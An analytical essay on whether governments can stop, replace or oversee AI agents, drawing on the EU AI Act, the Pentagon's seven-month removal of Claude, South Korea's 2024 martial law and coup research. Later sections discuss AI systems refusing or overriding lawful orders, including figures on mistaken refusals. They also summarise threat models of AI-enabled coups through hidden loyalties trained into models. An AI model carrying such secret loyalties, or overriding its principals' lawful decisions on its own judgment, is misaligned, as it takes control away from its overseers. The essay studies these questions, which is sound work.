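Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure. They must also stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the act generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have confirmed it. This resembles a two-key rule, but the act allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

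The high-risk list covers much of what a government might delegate, including systems that assess the reliability of evidence, profile suspects during investigations, decide who qualifies for public benefits and dispatch emergency services. The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its interruption duty does not cover the most heavily armed agents. A force that uses the same product for policing and for defence would have to meet the duty only for its police work.

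The duty also relies on the overseer to act. A high-risk system keeps running until someone stops it, and that person usually works for the organisation that uses it. A police employee who could stop the force's own software might hesitate to overrule a chief who relied on it. If permission to use the software expired regularly, the chief would have to keep justifying it to someone outside the force. Lawmakers could combine the two, using a stop button for emergencies and renewal votes for systems that have slowly become harmful.

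The duty was due to bind public authorities and developers from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and for some systems to 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but governments can meanwhile build services around systems that nobody has designed to be interrupted. It is harder to add a safe way to stop such a system once an office has got rid of the staff who used to do the work.

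On 30 November 2026, the day before the Lords returned to the Armed Forces Bill, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

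British history suggests that a compact to keep AI authority revocable would need an expiry date. Kings kept returning to Parliament because the Mutiny Act ran out, not because the Bill of Rights had stated a principle. Governments could similarly limit an AI system's access to police databases or weapons by having their legislatures approve that access for a year at a time.

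## Whether the state can do without the agent

A legislature that votes every year on an AI system's authority will keep renewing it if nobody else can do the system's work. Dependence can prevent the state from using a valid right to dismiss the agent, even when everyone obeys the law and the agent would not resist.

The German sociologist Max Weber described this problem for human officials in *Economy and Society* (1922). Modern states run on trained specialists who each handle one part of the work. Weber argued that once such a bureaucracy exists, the people it governs can neither do without it nor replace it. If the officials stopped working, chaos would follow, and a government could not quickly find replacements able to deal with it. He compared a minister facing such officials to an amateur facing experts.

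Weber argued that being indispensable was not enough to make officials the real rulers. If it were, he wrote, slaves would have ruled the economies that depended on their labour. But the owners could not have dismissed all their slaves, however little power the slaves had.

### Replacement time and the time a state can wait

The state can in practice dismiss an agent if replacing it takes less time than the state can go without the service. A land registry could close for a fortnight without much harm, so its managers could dismiss a contractor who takes ten days to replace. An emergency call centre can't close for even ten minutes, so its managers would need a replacement ready before dismissing a contractor.

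Both times depend on how much of the service the state needs immediately. If a benefits office needs 60 days to install a new payment system and claimants can go 14 days without money, dismissal fails the test. It would pass if retired clerks could pay the poorest claimants by hand within three days and the other claimants could wait 60 days.

The state avoids any gap in service if the agent keeps working while its replacement takes over. Organisations usually change suppliers this way, and it makes even a very long replacement process bearable. But the state then relies on the old agent until the handover ends, so this method is better suited to replacing an agent that performs poorly than one that is dangerous.

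### Air traffic controllers in 1981 and Iraqi soldiers in 2003

On 3 August 1981, nearly 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, which federal law forbade. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed the 11,345 who had not. The aviation agency had prepared a contingency plan. About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 non-striking controllers and 900 military controllers, together roughly a third of the usual number, ran the towers and radar rooms. About half of scheduled flights still flew at first, and before long about 80 per cent did.

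The reserve made the dismissal possible but did not replace the lost workforce. The agency expected to restore normal staffing within two years, but it took closer to ten. The government could do without the controllers Reagan dismissed because airlines and passengers could tolerate fewer flights for a long time, and because the supervisors had once been controllers.

On 23 May 2003, Paul Bremer, the head of the American-led occupation authority in Iraq, dissolved the Iraqi army of nearly 400,000 people. The occupation had about 150,000 American troops, few of whom spoke Arabic. It planned a new Iraqi army of 40,000, which would take at least two years to build. Looters were still emptying ministries, and the country needed soldiers sooner than that. Dismissed soldiers protested in Baghdad within weeks, and some former officers joined the insurgency.

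Bremer argued that there was no army left to dismiss, since the soldiers had gone home and looters had wrecked their barracks. His critics reply that American officers were already arranging to recall some of the soldiers. The insurgency had other causes, including the purge of Baath Party members from public jobs. Even if Bremer was right about the state of the army, his order gave up the quickest way to rebuild one. The dismissal was a disaster even though no general had refused to go.

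### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, dropped an AI system it relied on for military work, Anthropic's language model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

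That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract.

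On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase them out. He wrote that the government did not need the technology, and in the same post threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was not helpful during those six months.

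Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His position resembles Feaver and Kohn's principle that civilians have a right to be wrong, since a supplier that can forbid a lawful use takes a decision away from elected leaders. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, but said it could decline to supply Claude for uses it considered unsafe. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

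### Seven months to remove one model

The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days. The appeals court dated the order 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), while the district court dated it 5 March. Counting from 6 March, the deadline was 2 September.

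On 8 June, with more than half of that time gone, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Under Secretary Emil Michael estimated that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and said that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The BBC reported on 5 October, 213 days after the order, that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

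Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts the delay at more than a month, which fits the dates better than the roughly two months given by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. 정, retelling the BBC's story, attributes the delay to the number of systems that had Claude built into them.

Accounts also conflict over when the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir in which Claude helped to sort and analyse intelligence, moved to other models. Michael, who had reason to make the migration sound easy, said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which relies on the BBC's own sources, describes the move as something the department has "now" had to do. Both accounts could be true if Maven's main functions moved by early summer and some smaller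 ones kept using Claude until the autumn, but neither account confirms this.

Michael admitted that the department had made a mistake by relying on only one model, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. If that model had fallen behind its rivals, he said, soldiers would have had to use an inferior tool. He also said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

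The removal was quicker because rival suppliers were ready. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers to choose from. The department had taken 18 months to vet Anthropic for its Top Secret clearance. If every rival had needed vetting from scratch, that alone could have taken more than twice as long as the whole removal.

A replacement that works may still be worse than what it replaced. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon offered staff three rival models on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, from 31 August. An official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the platform, which could not build agents or connect to an email inbox, rather than the models. A minister who asks only whether a substitute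 exists would miss that difference.

### Two courts and the off switch

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had labelled the company a risk under two laws. Neither case was about whether the department could stop using Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". When she suspended the government's measures in March, she said her order did not require the department to keep using Claude. The department therefore had a clear legal right to stop using Claude throughout, and the seven months reflect the work of replacing it.

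On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had misused a law aimed at saboteurs. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal.

The Court of Appeals in Washington decided the other case on 25 September and upheld the label by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk, and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that, under the broader definition, the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on regulation.

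The courts also differed over how much control Anthropic kept over a model it had delivered. Michael had warned in the memorandum that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic denied having any back door or remote "kill switch". In Lin's court, it gave evidence that a model does not change after delivery and that the company cannot access it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and retreated from the claim.

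The appeals court majority in Washington replied that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

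Anthropic's evidence and the majority's reply concern different periods. If a supplier cannot switch off a model it has delivered, the state can keep using that model while it looks for another. The state is safe as long as the old model stays useful until a replacement is ready, which took about seven months in this case. The majority is concerned about the period after that, when the old model is out of date and the supplier decides how the next one behaves. The department tests each new version before using it and could reject a bad one, but tests can miss hidden behaviour.

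That concern applies to every developer. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, making a similar point about AI at the hearing in May. A defender of the ruling can answer that officials had a specific reason to expect trouble from Anthropic's next model, because the company had openly said which military uses it would not permit. Even so, uncertainty about future versions is a better argument for keeping several suppliers than for trusting a different one.

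Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering only deliberate subversion and deceit, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In October, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials argued similarly that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

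Their argument matters for replacement time, because a government that punishes suppliers for refusing its terms may later have fewer to choose from. So far, OpenAI, Google and xAI have been willing to supply the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to grant the request, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

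### An easy case that still took seven months

The dismissal of Claude was slow even under favourable conditions. Rivals were available, the supplier had offered to help, and Claude did not resist. The department also kept using Claude during the handover, so it never had to find out how long it could manage without any such system.

The Department of War might not have managed for long without Claude. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while the case went on. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that a suspension would prolong the military's dealings with an unwanted supplier of critical AI services during a conflict. Yet the department itself had chosen to prolong those dealings by up to six months. According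 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the department was contradicting itself by calling the company a security risk while requiring it to keep providing Claude.

Lin took the government's conduct as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. But they may have feared it and had no good alternative. A department that believed its AI system was working for the enemy, but needed seven months to replace it, would have had to keep using it or stop the work that depended on it.

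Civilian agencies removed Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, a Friday, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and the following Monday it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been safer to do that before the order. These agencies were probably able to act quickly because many of their staff used Claude as a general assistant, which an official can stop using in an afternoon. Software inside an intelligence platform is harder to remove because other software relies on its output.

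### Dependence in policing and administration

A state can remain tied to a supplier for years when it can't tolerate a gap in service. British police forces communicate over Airwave, a radio network that Motorola owns. In 2015 the Home Office signed contracts for a replacement, expecting to switch Airwave off around the end of 2019. By 2025 the target had moved to the end of 2029. Police officers can't go without radios for even an hour, so the government has to keep paying for Airwave until the replacement works. In 2023 the competition regulator estimated that Motorola could charge about £200 million a year more than it could in a competitive market, and capped its prices.

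A state may be unable to stop using a system, even one that has done serious harm. Errors in Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplies to the British Post Office, contributed to the wrongful convictions of hundreds of people who ran its branches. The Post Office has tried to replace Horizon but was still extending Fujitsu's contract in 2025, because the branches can't trade without the system.

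Neither of these systems depends on advanced AI. A police force that built its call handling, patrols and case searches around one company's AI could end up in the same position, with the added difficulty of having no written record of how the system reached its decisions. Engineers can test a new radio network against a specification, but officials replacing a system that ranks emergency calls might have only its past rankings, including its mistakes, to test the new one against.

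In 2017, police in the German state of Hesse began using Palantir's software to search across their databases, and forces in North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria later adopted it. The Maven case suggests that the platform is the hardest part of such an arrangement to replace, since the Pentagon changed the models inside Palantir's platform but kept the platform itself. A police force that can choose among several AI models may still depend on one company for the software that connects them to its records, so it should measure how long it would take to replace the platform as well as the model.

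### How human skills fade

A state could fall back on people if they still knew how to do the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, compares examinations that doctors did without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. After the introduction, the clinics used the AI for only some patients.

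| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Share that found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) | 28.4% | 22.4% |

In one study, doctors who had become used to AI help found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients when working without it than they had before AI was introduced, although each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study was not randomised, and differences between the patients or busier clinics might explain part of the fall. The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the result holds elsewhere, a government that switched off an AI system could get a worse service than before it bought the system, even with the same staff.

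Some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' handling of the controls had slipped a little but was mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. The office equivalent would be clerks who could still enter a claim by hand but had forgotten how to recognise a suspicious one.

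Officials who remember the old work also leave. If a tenth of them go each year and nobody trains successors, fewer than half remain after seven years. The time needed to replace the agent therefore grows even if nobody intends it to. An agency that automates its junior posts will eventually have managers who have never done the work. The controllers' strike would have ended differently if the supervisors had spent their careers watching software direct aircraft.

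### The cost of being able to leave

A government can shorten the time it takes to replace an AI system by keeping staff who can do the work, paying a second supplier, or rehearsing the system's withdrawal. In a hypothetical case, an agency pays 100 a year for an AI service and can manage without it for 14 days. Each further day does harm worth 2. With no preparation, replacement takes 214 days, so suddenly withdrawing the service would do harm worth 400.

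| Preparation | Cost per year | Effect on a sudden dismissal | Harm that remains | Worth its cost if the yearly chance of a sudden dismissal exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Replacement takes 214 days | 400 | |
| Rehearsals | 1 | Replacement takes 114 days | 200 | 0.5% |
| Second supplier | 10 | Replacement takes 14 days | 0 | 2.5% |
| Human reserve | 24 | Staff do the most urgent work from the first day | 100 | 8% |

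In a rehearsal, officials switch the system off in one office, perhaps for an hour at first, and time how long the staff take to resume urgent work. This takes little effort because most of the problems it turns up are ones that people can fix in advance, such as a forgotten database or a password that only the supplier knows. It also measures replacement time, which officials would otherwise have to guess. Rehearsals alone do not make dismissal practical in the example, since 114 days is still far longer than 14.

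The ransomware attack on Ireland's health service in May 2021 gives a better idea of what suddenly withdrawing an AI agent would be like than the Pentagon's handover does. The attack forced the service to shut down its computers overnight. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took about four months. Staff could still treat emergencies because they knew how to work without the computers.

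A second supplier can take over the whole service only if it already does some of the live work. If it had a contract but had never connected to the agency's records, most of the work of replacing the first supplier would remain. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, which should let it dismiss one faster next time. Having several suppliers helps less if the rival models share the fault that led to the dismissal.

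People are the most expensive reserve in the example, and the only one that helps if officials lose confidence in AI systems generally, but people need practice. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, but resumed in 2015 because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. An agency could similarly have each official decide one case in ten without the AI system, which would also regularly provide independent human decisions to compare with the system's.

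The right mix of fallbacks depends on how long the public can wait. A tax office could rely on rehearsals and a second supplier, because most of its work can be done a month late. An emergency call centre needs people on the premises who can take over within minutes, even if they handle calls more slowly than the system did.

A second supplier is useful even in years when nobody is dismissed. A company that knows its customer can leave has less room to raise prices than Motorola had with Airwave, and more reason to fix faults when officials complain. In the example, the second supplier costs 10 a year. If the yearly chance of a sudden dismissal is 1 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of only 4, so a finance ministry will be tempted to cancel it. But the supplier would pay for itself if the threat of leaving saved the agency another 6 a year.

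Legislatures could protect this spending by linking it to the renewal of an AI system's authority. Before voting to extend that authority for another year, members could ask how long the last rehearsal took and how long the public could have waited. If the rehearsal took longer than the public could have waited, members would know that they could not safely vote against the extension.

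## When the commander is the one who should be removed

A government that can stop, retrain or replace every armed agent it employs is safe from those agents. A president who has lost an election could use the same power to stay in office. Inspectors, loyal commanders and a palace guard help a civilian leader control soldiers, whatever the leader wants them to do.

Citizens also need to be able to remove the civilians who control the army, and an obedient army can make that harder. In July 2021 Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament, and soldiers kept its speaker out of the building. The army obeyed its elected civilian commander, so civilian control was intact, but citizens lost the legislature that could have checked him.

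Many constitutions therefore divide authority over the armed forces. In the United States, the president commands them, Congress funds them and makes their rules, and the Senate confirms senior officers. Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, explains that the framers did this because they saw the military as the main potential threat to the new republic. But a president can send troops to a parliament within minutes, while a legislature that stops their pay may wait weeks for any effect. South Korea's constitution adds a faster check. The president can declare martial law but must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it.

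### Why self-coups usually succeed

In Asia Times, the political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright count 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders between 1945 and December 2024. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. A third of the 46 took place in the last ten years of the period. Goldsmith (2024) verified 147 self-coups by national leaders of every kind between 1950 and 2022.

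A sitting leader starts with an advantage that other plotters have to create. His orders come through the usual channels, so soldiers expect one another to obey them, and an officer who refuses looks like the rebel. In the earlier illustration of a unit choosing sides, the president would at first get the 3 points for legality. Leaders, like generals, also choose when to act, which raises their success rate.

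### Six hours of martial law in Seoul

By late 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, faced an opposition majority that had brought 22 impeachment motions against his officials and was cutting his budget. On the night of 3 December he declared martial law on television. A decree then banned all activity by the National Assembly and political parties. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) gives the times of the main events.

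| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 22:46 | A colonel refuses army helicopters entry to Seoul's airspace, the first of three refusals |
| 23:40 | The helicopters reach the National Assembly |
| 01:02 | The Assembly votes to end martial law |
| About 04:30 | Yoon lifts it |

About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances, according to ICONnect, a constitutional law blog, and some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in. In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), the Constitutional Court found that Yoon ordered Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's Special Warfare Command, to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough lawmakers had gathered to vote.

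A week later, Kwak told a parliamentary committee how he had responded. He had asked his field commanders whether to fire warning shots or cut off the electricity, and they said no, according to Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*. The Korea Times (2024) reports that he then halted the troops' entry. Yoon also called the head of the Capital Defense Command. In Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*, an officer who overheard the calls recalls Yoon saying that the troops should keep trying even if the vote passed, because he could declare martial law two or three more times.

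Other officers stalled or objected. An airborne brigade commander kept the live ammunition himself, according to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025). Won writes that all seven members of a counterintelligence unit's legal office objected to searching the National Election Commission's servers. A legal officer in the army's 1st Corps reported that the corps's orders were illegal, and it sent no troops, although other corps did. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored Yoon's order to help with arrests.

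### How much the soldiers' reluctance explains

The helicopters' delay of about 40 minutes, which Won and The Diplomat both emphasise, can't explain the outcome alone. The helicopters still arrived 82 minutes before the vote, and soldiers broke windows and entered the main building. The motion needed 151 votes out of 300 and received 190, so it would have failed if soldiers had removed 40 of the lawmakers who voted for it. The soldiers' restraint in those 82 minutes probably mattered more than their late arrival.

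GIGA (2025), a German research institute, gives the soldiers much less credit. It attributes the failure to the opposition parties and to the citizens who confronted the troops, and points out that many units complied with unlawful orders. Soldiers did take over the Election Commission's offices that night, where they met less resistance. The comparison suggests their reluctance depended partly on facing a crowd, although filming computers is also easier to do in good conscience than dragging out lawmakers.

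Some of the hesitation probably came from confusion. The Diplomat quotes a retired general's complaint that commanders received only broad instructions such as "occupy the National Assembly". The court that later convicted Yoon of insurrection found that his planning was not meticulous and that he had tried to limit the use of force. A better-prepared president might have met less reluctance.

South Korea's Constitutional Court credited both the citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties by the military and police" for the quick vote to end martial law. That seems the fairest reading, though a single case can't show exactly how much each contributed. The soldiers' reluctance gave 190 lawmakers time to vote, which eager soldiers would have prevented. That time was useful because lawmakers and citizens had come to the Assembly, and because the Assembly had the legal power to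 end martial law and used it.

Refusal is also hard to tell from slow obedience. Won praises Colonel Cho Sung-hyun for stopping his troops before they crossed a bridge on the way to the Assembly. One special prosecutor judged his conduct passive or a refusal and did not charge him. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that a second team indicted him in August 2026 for taking part in the insurrection. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports evidence that he told soldiers at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons. A colonel might say this to prevent bloodshed or to prepare to drag out lawmakers. Officers who follow the case may conclude that they should refuse openly next time, or that they would be safer obeying.

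### Removing Yoon and putting him on trial

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended his powers. He stayed in his residence, where hundreds of agents from the Presidential Security Service kept protecting him even though his powers were suspended, and they blocked the first attempt to arrest him. Investigators and police arrested him on 15 January.

On 4 April 2025 all eight justices of the Constitutional Court voted to remove Yoon, who had argued that he declared martial law only to warn the public about the opposition. Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (2025) that the court rejected this argument because the law requires an actual crisis that the police can't manage.

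In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. La Vie Zine's *South Korea's former president Yoon Suk Yeol jailed for life* (2026) reports that the judge cited the case of Charles I of England, who led troops into parliament, to show that a head of state can commit insurrection by attacking the legislature. Yoon has appealed. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, which he received partly for using his security forces to resist arrest, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that on 4 December an appeals court reduced another of his sentences from 30 years to 23. That case concerns drones that Yoon sent over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law.

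### The American dismissals of 2025

Yoon had given important security posts to former pupils of his high school, which in GIGA's view made it easier for him to mobilise the army. Donald Trump changed the US military leadership faster. According to Rosa Brooks, the officers he dismissed in the first two months of his second term included the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the Coast Guard and the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He replaced them with people he considered more loyal to his agenda.

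None of the officers resisted. If the test of civilian control is whether a dismissed general leaves, the United States passed it repeatedly. Rosa Brooks accepts that civilians were "most assuredly controlling the military" but calls the dismissals a disturbing break with the past.

Any single dismissal can be defended well by arguing that a president is entitled to choose his commanders and that Feaver and Kohn's right to be wrong covers bad choices. But a series of dismissals changes who remains to object to an unlawful order. Military lawyers matter especially here because an officer who doubts an order asks a lawyer about it. In Seoul, the lawyers' answers kept an army corps in its barracks. The dismissal of American military lawyers doesn't prove that their replacements would approve an unlawful order, but it does give the replacements a reason to think about their jobs before objecting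 to one.

Rosa Brooks also argues that scholars who watch only the military may miss other ways to coerce people. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a small team under Elon Musk, took control of payroll, personnel and data systems across the federal government. Within weeks it had put thousands of employees on leave and frozen billions of dollars in spending. Some senior officials lost access to their buildings and computers overnight. Musk also owns Starlink, the satellite network that American forces use for some communications. He declined to provide Starlink service in Crimea for a planned Ukrainian attack.

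These cases differ from a coup because the president had authorised the team's access, and people could challenge its actions in court. Still, a few dozen people with control of shared computer systems did what would once have required the cooperation of officials in every department.

### Taking power with fewer people

In a 2016 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Heather Roff made an early version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument that automated forces would make rulers less dependent on people. Roff worried about authoritarian rulers acquiring autonomous weapons linked to surveillance systems, but accepted that rulers would still need bureaucracies and that people might eventually rebel. A reader replied that even partly automated forces would help a ruler, because the operators of riot-control robots would work in a handful of places, where a few armed loyalists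 could guard them, and would leave a digital record of everything they did.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument to democracies and to the leaders of AI companies. It describes three ways AI could let a very small group seize power.

AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. For example, a government in a hurry might buy military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

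Loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI systems could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, and the army could eventually buy one.

Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. They would then have expert help with strategy, hacking and weapons design without recruiting human experts who might report them.

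| Route to power | People whose help or silence becomes unnecessary | Safeguards that Forethought proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one leader | Soldiers and officials | Rules that AI must follow the law; a limit on how much military AI one person can direct |
| Secret loyalty | Engineers | Audits of models, training data and code; security that senior executives can't bypass |
| Exclusive access | Planners, hackers and weapons designers | Sharing capabilities with several independent bodies; buying military AI from several suppliers |

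Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It replies that some of them take more than one person to remove, and that a leader who never sees an easy opportunity may never try. Sharing capabilities is also risky, because a system that helps a legislature check the president may also help a terrorist. Forethought would reduce that risk by sharing capabilities with selected bodies rather than the public, but someone would still have to choose those bodies.

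The argument also rests on scenarios that, when Forethought published it in April 2025, required AI far more capable than any that existed. The hidden loyalties that researchers could then train into models were basic and easy to discover. Secret loyalties also require a developer to control a model's aims precisely, and a developer who can't reliably train a model to obey the law may not be able to train it to obey him either.

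Replacing soldiers with machines might do most of its harm by encouraging self-coups by leaders who would otherwise not try. More than four in five elected leaders who attempted one succeeded with human forces, so machines might not raise the success rate much. But that rate covers only leaders who tried. Forty-six attempts in about eighty years is a small number for all the world's democracies, and some leaders may have held back because they expected their soldiers to refuse. Nobody has counted them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

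### Whether an AI system should refuse unlawful orders

Soldiers must generally obey orders, but not clearly unlawful ones. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), compare how far this exception extends. An American soldier may disobey only if the ordered act is clearly unlawful. A German soldier may also disobey an order that violates human dignity or serves no military purpose.

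Some lawyers and developers want AI systems to have a similar duty. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their principals tell them to. They warn of "AI henchmen" loyal enough to commit crimes for whoever employed them. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic argues that those who seize power illegitimately have always needed many people to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if the company asks.

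The events in Seoul suggest which orders a machine could sensibly refuse. At half past ten that night, an AI system could not easily have judged whether the declaration of martial law was valid. Yoon was the lawful president, and the Constitutional Court took 111 days to decide his case, in a 114-page ruling. The order to drag lawmakers out of the Assembly was much easier to judge. Because the constitution lets the Assembly end martial law, even a valid declaration could not have justified stopping the vote.

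A short list of forbidden acts would also reduce mistaken refusals. Suppose an army's AI systems receive a million orders a year, of which ten are unlawful. The systems recognise 95 per cent of the unlawful orders but wrongly refuse one lawful order in a thousand. They would refuse nine or ten unlawful orders and about 1,000 lawful ones, so about 99 per cent of their refusals would be mistakes. Now suppose they could refuse only orders directed at legislatures, courts or elections, and that they received 1,000 of these, including all ten unlawful ones. They would wrongly refuse about one lawful order, and about nine in ten refusals would be correct. But the systems would obey every other kind of unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners, unless lawmakers added it to the list.

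Wrongful refusals could do great harm in war, which is why an American appeals court worried about AI models failing during military operations. Every copy of a system might also make the same mistake at once. Grimal and Pollard compare an AI system that overrides human error to a mechanism that stops an aircraft from stalling. They acknowledge that such a mechanism led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max, after faulty sensor readings caused it to push down the noses of two airliners, which crashed, killing 346 people.

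The two lawyers would let a machine reject even a lawful order if it detected human error, including motives such as revenge. This goes much further than a soldier's duty. A commander would have to justify his reasons to the system as well as give a lawful order, and elected leaders would lose their right to make mistaken but lawful decisions.

Some defenders of civilian control are troubled even by the refusal of unlawful orders. Junotane's blog post *Is South Korea's democracy stronger after Yoon?* objects to the South Korean military's declared refusal to carry out future martial law orders, because a future president might face a real invasion, and martial law would then be lawful. The objection is sound against a blanket refusal but weaker against a refusal to attack the legislature, because no emergency makes such an attack lawful.

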